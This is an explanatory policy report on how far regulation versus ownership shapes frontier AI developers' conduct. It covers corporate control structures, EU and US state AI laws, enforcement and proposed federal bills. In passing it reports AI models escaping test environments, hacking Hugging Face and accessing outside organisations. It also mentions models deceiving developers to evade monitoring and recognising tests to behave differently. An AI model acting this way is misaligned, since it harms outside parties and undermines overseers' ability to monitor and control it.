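# Regulating AI companies and owning them: which does more to shape their conduct

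## What is the difference between regulating a company and owning it?

Privately owned companies build most of the world's leading AI models. Policy writers call the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models frontier developers, and the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A government can influence what these companies do in two broad ways. It can regulate them by writing rules, checking whether they follow the rules and penalising those that don't. Or it can own all or part of a company and use the powers that company law gives to owners. It can also do both.

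"Conduct" here means how a developer tests its models for safety, when it releases them, how well it protects them from theft, whether it reports incidents, and how fast it develops more capable models. Prices, jobs and taxes matter too, but they are separate questions.

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model on the 15th, when its safety tests will be complete. After a competitor launches something impressive, the chief executive decides to release the model on the 1st instead, with the tests unfinished. Who could stop the early release, and what would they need to do so?

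### Limits from outside

A regulator has no general say in a company's plans, but it can act when the company breaks a rule. To stop an early release, it needs a rule against releasing a model before testing ends, and it has to find out about the new date within two weeks. It then has to show that the company broke the rule, with enough evidence to survive a court challenge. Finally, it needs an enforcement instrument, meaning a legal or practical way of making the company comply, such as a fine, an inspection or a stop order (an official order to halt the training, release or use of a model).

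Rules work only on verifiable conduct, meaning behaviour that an outsider can prove to a court or regulator. An outsider can establish whether a test report existed on the day of release. It is harder to prove whether the testers had enough time to investigate what worried them, because that is mostly a matter of judgement, which a company's lawyers can dispute for years. The company also wrote the test plan, so it can rewrite it, drop the slowest tests and declare the rest complete.

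A fine also comes after the release. It may make the chief executive more careful next time, but the model is already in use, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), no order can bring back the copies. Licensing addresses this by forbidding an activity until an authority approves it. The company must show that it has done the tests before it can go ahead, but this delays harmless releases too.

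### Powers from inside

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on profits and a vote. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and fire the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company, so shareholders don't normally set release dates. But a controlling owner has residual control rights, the right to decide whatever laws and contracts leave open. Economists have built formal theories of the firm on that right. An owner with enough votes can stop an early release just because the test results seem worrying, even if no rule forbids the release and there is no evidence of a breach.

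An owner's power to stop a release depends on how many votes it has. A minority shareholder with a tenth of the votes can write to the board, complain in public, vote against directors at the next annual meeting, or sell. These steps are unlikely to affect a release that is days away, and the shareholder probably doesn't know that the date has changed. A majority owner can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive, and because everyone involved knows this, a phone call from the owner is often enough. But the majority owner will use this power only if they hear about the plan and object to it, and they may be the person who wanted to beat the competitor.

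The chief executive is in the strongest position because he or she knows the state of the tests, directs the staff and sets the schedule. Unless a law, a contract or a board rule prevents it, the chief executive can release the model on the 1st.

### Profits, votes and the person who decides

"Owning" a company can mean receiving its profits, holding formal authority over it, or deciding in practice what it does. In a family bakery, one person may do all three. At the AI companies, these roles are divided among different parties, and at two of the companies they are divided to an unusual degree.

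Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, is the clearest case of investors owning shares in a company without controlling it. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's holding after the sale at 14.6% of the stock and Google's at 13.4%. Their shares earn the same profits as other shares but carry no vote on general matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that preceded the sale, a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Another special share, also with no claim on profits, lets a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors, and the general vote fills the other three seats.

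The public can buy ordinary shares, which carry the remaining 49.9% of the vote. Anthropic warns that these shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Under this structure, Amazon could not vote against the early release. The trust could replace the directors it had chosen with more cautious ones, who could then overrule the chief executive, but that is a slow way to change the release date. Amazon and Google have another kind of leverage because both also supply Anthropic with computing. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those terms to press for a decision about a model.

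OpenAI separates control from financial ownership. When it restructured in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation took 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Yet the Foundation alone appoints every director and can replace them at any time. This control comes from a special share that is separate from the 26%, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a commentary from a coalition critical of the restructuring. The Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board. The same share gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that the company's articles leave undefined. Not For Private Gain, another campaign group, interprets the Foundation's rights to include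 the power to halt a model's release.

The Foundation has the formal power to stop the early release outright, without proving a breach or first replacing a director, but it might not use that power. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the boards of the charity and the company as virtually identical, with members who largely defer to the chief executive, Sam Altman. That is a journalist's judgement, and no known case of a release being blocked or allowed settles whether it is right. The boards also overlap slightly less now, because the OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee, and he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano had worked at CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

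The OpenAI Foundation, which has the power to delay a model, also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's share price. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Anthropic's trust has no such holding, but the company's co-founders do. Lichtenberg reports that they have about 240 million ordinary shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, though each has pledged to give away 80% of it.

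The other three developers have simpler ownership. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, and Alphabet's founders hold shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds the same kind of shares in Meta. xAI became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), filed that May to sell shares to the public, names Musk as chief executive.

| Developer | Who receives the profits | Who holds formal authority | Who decides day to day |
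|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26%, employees and other investors 47% (October 2025) | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors | Sam Altman |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, the rest mainly founders, employees and other investors (November 2026) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven directors); co-founders (the other three) | Dario Amodei |
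| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's board, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin the dominant voters | Demis Hassabis, under Alphabet's chief executive |
| Meta | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI (SpaceX) | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk, with a majority of votes | Elon Musk |

The percentages in the second column don't reliably predict the names in the third. A government that bought a tenth of Meta on the stock market would collect a tenth of the dividends, but Mark Zuckerberg could outvote it every time. It is harder to say how much the charters of OpenAI and Anthropic restrain anyone, and that depends on how the people holding those special shares use them.

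### The range between a rule and a takeover

Disclosure rules, the lightest form of state control, require a developer to publish or hand over information such as test results or a list of incidents. In the invented case, the public would learn that the tests were unfinished, possibly after the release. Closer checking means sending people into the company. An external auditor, an outside firm that the developer usually pays, might discover the shortened tests at the next annual review. An embedded evaluator, a government tester who works inside the company with standing access to its models, would probably hear about the new date the same afternoon. Neither can stop the release just by knowing about it, so the state needs a stop order or a licensing system to do that.

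The remaining forms involve shares. A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto named decisions, however little the share is worth. If model releases are on the list, a government with a golden share can refuse the early date without having to prove anything. If the list covers only foreign takeovers and the sale of subsidiaries, the government cannot use the share to refuse the date. Like a regulation, a golden share therefore covers only the problems its drafters foresaw.

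An ordinary government stake, meaning shares with or without votes, costs much more and may bring less. The United States already has one in the chipmaker Intel, and President Trump showed interest during 2026 in similar stakes in AI developers. The Council on Foreign Relations describes such interventions as part of a single, evolving pattern in the administration's dealings with business, and notes that both the libertarian senator Rand Paul and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer have objected to them. A majority stake is different because it lets the state choose the board. The US government held one in General Motors after the 2009 rescue.

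Nationalisation, the transfer of a company to state ownership, is at the far end. The chief executive then answers to officials, so the release date depends on what they want, and they may want the model released before the 1st.

A state can sometimes control a company more by regulating it than by owning part of it. A licensing authority that owns no shares can block a release that a government with 10% of the stock could only object to.

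### Soft nationalisation

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) use the title phrase to mean growing state control over companies that remain privately owned. They were responding to a prediction, made most prominently by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, that the US government would gather frontier AI into one state project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke thought this unlikely because officials would worry about losing the technical lead that private competition had produced. They also thought that companies like Microsoft and Google were too big to take over, and that their AI laboratories were too entangled with the rest of the business to separate cleanly. Finally, they argued that the government could get most of what it wanted for national security without taking the companies over.

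They expected the US government to adopt one measure after another as its worries grew, and they listed thirteen sets of measures. Some are ordinary regulation, such as reporting requirements and approval before large training runs. Others involve the government more closely in the company, through permanent liaisons, security clearances for researchers, and official board seats. The list also includes share purchases, up to a full buyout. In the mildest of their three scenarios, set in 2027, foreign rivals hire away American researchers, and the government responds by limiting where key staff may travel and work. The government takes over a company only in the most severe scenario, set in 2035. After a biotech start-up's model makes it easy to design lethal viruses, the government buys the start-up and bans similar private research.

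The most important idea for comparing regulation with ownership is Cheng and Katzke's distinction between owning frontier AI and controlling it. They made it in the discussion that followed, after a reader objected that the case against full nationalisation treats AI like a normal technology. The reader argued that a government truly frightened of superintelligence would overcome the legal obstacles and the cost. Cheng and Katzke replied that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control, over cyber operations, weapons and China's access to the technology. It could control all of those firmly while private shareholders kept the company and ran the commercial side much as before. It is unclear what ownership would add that would justify the legal and political trouble.

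According to the same answer, full nationalisation might still be the eventual outcome, but several years of lesser measures would probably come first, because political systems move slowly and policymakers did not yet share the researchers' fears. Neither side had much evidence in 2024, and the underlying disagreement is about how alarmed officials will become.

The concept of soft nationalisation is too broad. If it includes both a reporting requirement and a government-appointed board, almost anything a state does will seem to confirm the forecast. The distinction underlying it has held up better. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the first clashes of 2026, argues that soft nationalisation is already under way in the United States and predicts that it will advance in stages. The government would first get to see what developers are doing,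 then set conditions on what they may do, then draw them into defence and intelligence work. It would seize companies only if all that failed, or in a crisis. According to the article, China has less need to seize anything because it can already steer private developers through registration rules, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power.

The Cairo Review argues that the two sides in Washington are fighting over authority over model releases, and that the company, the cloud provider that hosts the model and the government all have some claim to it. In 2026 the US government, acting as neither Anthropic's owner nor a licensing authority, directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model the company had judged ready for the public.

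## Which laws bind AI companies now, and how are they enforced?

In Europe and the United States, the two laws written for advanced AI that bind frontier developers today are the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, and the White House's executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme. Older laws on consumer protection, personal data and defective products also apply to AI companies, and some have had more visible effects so far than the new ones.

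### Which companies the laws cover

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to European Commission guidance. Every such provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must also test the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice that spells out the duties, or by other means.

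The American state laws cover fewer companies and fewer kinds of harm than the EU rules. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and reserve most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments by the Washington think tank CSIS.

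The state laws mainly require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. If the developer that brought its release forward from the 15th to the 1st had promised in its framework to finish testing first, the early release would break California law. If it had promised only to do whatever testing it considered appropriate, the state would have a much weaker case. The developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

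An early dispute over SB 53 was about wording of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could not take its complaint to court, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. No penalty under the law is publicly known.

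### Obtaining information

A developer knows far more about its models than any authority does, so many of the new powers are for gathering information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents a provider must keep, plus "any additional information" it needs to judge compliance, as the law firm Orrick (2024) notes. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models, can talk to the company informally beforehand. Refusing to answer or giving a misleading answer is itself a finable offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

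Companies must also report some incidents without being asked. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

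The definition of an incident in California's SB 53 matters more than the reporting deadline. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Break-ins like these probably fall outside the law's reporting duty if nobody is hurt.

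California requires large developers to regularly send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which the AI Office might have to ask for. New York and Illinois will require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them.

Employees are another source of information. SB 53 lets safety staff sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger. Illinois has similar protections, but the RAISE Act has none. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the office to a dangerous model.

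### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were not simple, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

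Many of the questions were about copyright. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal enquiries. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how closely they monitor its use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

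The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent the requests, a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients.

The summer's break-ins soon became the main test of the new powers. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the incidents before going public, Euronext reported. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The officials were better placed to know, but on both accounts the Commission depended on the company to disclose what had happened.

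Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these inadequate and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

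The Act may not cover the break-ins. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters in October that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

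The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but this probably does little to help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an escape well. The Commission would have a better argument if one of the models involved was already on sale, because the duty to assess and reduce its risks would already apply. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can police the models that a company sells, but has little say over what happens in the laboratory beforehand.

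Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had gained powers to inspect, order changes and impose fines four months earlier, but had publicly used only its power to request information.

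### Inspecting models and auditing companies

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request the source code and access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means. The office can run these tests when a company's documents leave it unclear whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. A compliance test therefore has to wait until the office has requested documents. The Act does not provide for embedded evaluators, so a test would probably come too late to reveal that a company had moved a release date two weeks earlier.

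Europe's rules rely heavily on companies' own declarations. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for example by verifying how much computing a developer used and what its safety evaluations found. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

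The three state laws do not give officials a comparable right to test models. Illinois comes closest, requiring large developers to hire an external auditor every year from 2028, but it has no licensing system for the auditors. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. New York's legislators dropped one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Both laws now require companies only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

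Data protection authorities have older inspection powers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets them demand access to a company's premises and equipment. They can use these powers only to investigate how the company handles personal data, which includes much of what a chatbot does but very little of what happens in a test of a model's hacking ability.

### Ordering changes and withdrawing a model

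Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can demand measures against a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Under the Act, a withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate, though a company would surely go to court over one ordered without an evaluation. The AI Office may negotiate first. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

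This is a limited stop order. The Act calls such a measure a "request", and the penalty for ignoring one is a fine. The power covers only the EU market, so a developer that withdrew a model there could still train it, use it internally and sell it in the United States.

None of the state laws expressly lets an official halt a model. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped that ban from the final law during negotiations.

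Data protection law has already taken a leading AI product off the market in one country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, because it doubted that the company had a legal basis for the processing and found no checks on users' ages. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing the data, so it blocked the service there. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and a question about users' age. The order worked quickly because the authority relied on a breach of ordinary privacy rules and didn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. The changes it obtained also concerned privacy.

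The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has made companies delete models. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app developer, required the company to destroy facial recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum was small, and the FTC has not imposed that remedy on a frontier developer.

### Fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (summarised in WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, a law firm's publication). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

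The same maximum fine applies whether a company breaks a safety duty, withholds documents, denies access to a model or ignores a request under Article 93. A company can therefore be fined as much for obstructing an investigation as for the breach the investigation might have uncovered.

The American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act allows the same for a first violation and, like SB 315, up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's legislature had originally approved limits of $10 million and $30 million for the RAISE Act. California's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws don't clearly cap what a company can owe for several violations on the same day, so the total could be higher.

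### Attorneys general and lawsuits

State attorneys general can already use general consumer protection laws against AI companies. Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, and most also prohibit unfair ones. Under these laws, attorneys general can demand documents, ask courts to order changes to a product, and seek a penalty for each violation. In California the penalty is up to $2,500, and courts can count violations by the number of people affected. A practice that misled a million users could in theory lead to a $2.5 billion penalty, though courts have wide discretion to set a lower one.

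Attorneys general from 42 states are jointly investigating OpenAI. Together they have a legal staff that few of the states could afford alone, and a company that settles with all of them will usually find it simpler to change its product nationwide. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had separate authority over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and they negotiated conditions before allowing its 2025 restructuring.

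California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026, after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Two days later, Bonta sent the company a formal demand to stop, but it had already announced limits on the feature. Regulators in several other countries were also threatening action or blocking Grok, so it is hard to say how much California contributed to the change.

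People who suffer harm can also sue. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. They argued that its design was defective and that it lacked proper warnings. OpenAI announced parental controls within days. American product liability law developed around physical goods, so such cases depend partly on whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against another chatbot company, Character.AI, over the death of a 14-year-old. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury never decided the case.

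The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must show that a defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, may presume that the product was defective. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and only individuals can claim.

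Lawsuits can also cost companies far more than the penalties in the state AI laws. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books, 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But only an identifiable person or group that has already been harmed can sue. If the developer in the invented case releases its model with the tests unfinished and nothing goes wrong, nobody has a claim.

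### Penalties for individuals

None of the four AI laws has a penalty aimed at individual executives. Under general law, executives are liable mainly for what they tell investors. The chief executive of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years in prison. This rule now covers Anthropic's chief executive as well as Alphabet's and Meta's. A chief executive could be punished under it for a false account of safety testing if that made the reports misleading, but not for deciding to skip the tests.

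Computer crime law is poorly suited to the 2026 break-ins. The main federal hacking statute requires a person to have gained access knowingly or intentionally, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove if a model escaped from a test its developers believed was sealed.

| Regime | Trigger | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties on general-purpose models; refusal of documents, access or requested measures | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the EU market, but not training or sales elsewhere |
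| California SB 53 | Failure to publish or follow a framework or to report an incident; false statements about catastrophic risk | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | No express power |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Breach of duties on frameworks, incident reports and state filings | New York attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No express power |
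| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Breach of similar duties, plus annual audits from 2028 | Illinois attorney general | $3 million for repeat violations | No express power |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Unlawful handling of personal data | National data protection authorities | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in effect, by banning the processing of personal data |
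| US consumer protection law | Unfair or deceptive practices | FTC and state attorneys general | Varies; in California, $2,500 per violation | Sometimes, through a court order or settlement |
| Product liability law | Harm from a defective product | Injured people, through the courts | Damages, usually without a fixed limit | Rarely; the usual remedy is money |

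## What would much stricter regulation involve?

A much stricter regime would require AI developers to get permission at several points between planning a model and selling it. Most AI laws now in force let developers act without prior approval and hold them accountable afterwards. No American statute requires such permission yet, although the White House improvised a similar arrangement in 2026. Four bills and drafts in Congress would write parts of such a regime into law.

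### One model under a strict regime

Suppose the developer that moved its release from the 15th to the 1st is now planning its next model. The steps below come from several bills and proposals, none of which contains them all.

Under a stricter regime, a developer would need the regulator's permission before training a model that requires more than a set amount of computing. It would have to say how much computing it plans to use and what it expects the model to be able to do. Computing is a convenient trigger because companies reserve chips well ahead and so know the figure early. The EU already requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. Since nobody can test a model before it exists, officials would have little evidence beyond the size of the run, the abilities of the previous model and the company's record. If they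 refused permission, the company could change its plan or go to court. American judges usually ask whether an agency followed its procedures and gave adequate reasons, so a company with a good technical argument could still lose.

Inspectors would also check whether a thief could copy the model's weights. They would have firmer evidence here, because they can see who has access, read the logs and hire hackers to attempt a break-in. A company that disagreed with them would typically call the weakness minor or offer a cheaper fix, and the inspectors would decide whether to accept its response. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would make any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights a reportable incident. The bill leaves most security details to a framework written by the company, which must meet minimum requirements set by a new official in the Commerce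 Department.

Developers normally let their staff use a model before releasing it to the public. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside the companies to test models before this internal use and again before release. That would close the gap that the research exemption may leave in the EU's AI Act. The evaluators would measure the results against government safety standards. But a test is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't, because the testers may have missed the right prompt, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. An evaluator and a company could honestly disagree about the same results. The company could ask for more tests, add safeguards, or let fewer staff use the model in the meantime.

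The government can control the release itself by requiring a licence or by keeping a power to block it, and the choice matters most when officials are slow. A developer that needs a licence has to wait for officials to grant one, but under a power to block it can release the model unless they step in. In the invented case, a licence would prevent the early release by default, whereas a power to block would prevent it only if a senior official acted in time.

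A company that loses at this stage would probably want to go to court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. They had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Court cases take months, and a model loses much of its commercial value in that time, so most companies would settle with the regulator even if they expected to win.

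The company would have to keep reporting after the release. Under the July FRONTIER text, it would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was injured. This definition is broader than California's and would probably have covered the summer's break-ins. The company would first decide for itself whether an event met the definition, and would risk a fine if a court later disagreed. Every three months, it would also send officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

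The last step is an emergency stop order. Representative Sara Jacobs, sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants to reserve this power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The company would normally have to obey the order before challenging it, since an order that waits for a judge is of little use in an emergency. Because the evidence might be one incident report, or intelligence that officials refuse to share, this is the easiest of these powers to misuse. The company's main protection would be a prompt hearing after the order.

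### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, before Washington turned against regulation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, partly to give Congress data for later rules.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill. The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan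 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that these could include the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, with a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft's frontier provisions with the FRONTIER Act, which limited preemption to three functions. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls it "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power.

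The July text puts companies in tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents and publish a report when it releases the model. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million in revenue, would have to publish a safety framework and have an outside audit every year. If its spending reached $10 billion and its revenue $5 billion, it would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

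The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften the findings first. It would have a strong reason to report problems, because it would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

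The July text defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a new model will help kill 50 people, and the benefits are nearly as uncertain. A developer could defend almost any release by forecasting large enough benefits. The verifier would be making a judgement that a court would find hard to call wrong.

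The penalties are heavier than California's. The July text allows up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so one breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million. The fine for operating without registering is $10,000 a day, which is small for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI, but the US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

The new Commerce Department official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This is a flaw if training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model might then need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The duty to hire a verifier would also start late. The official would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest companies would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire one.

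Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it relies on verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

### The stricter bills

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and called for a law requiring all of them to have such monitors. Under the MONITOR Act, as under FRONTIER, independent verification organisations would do the checking, so the government would base its decisions largely on evidence gathered by private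 bodies.

The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would give the government the most direct role of the three. Government evaluators would test the models, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position after the July hack would have a clearer claim for damages.

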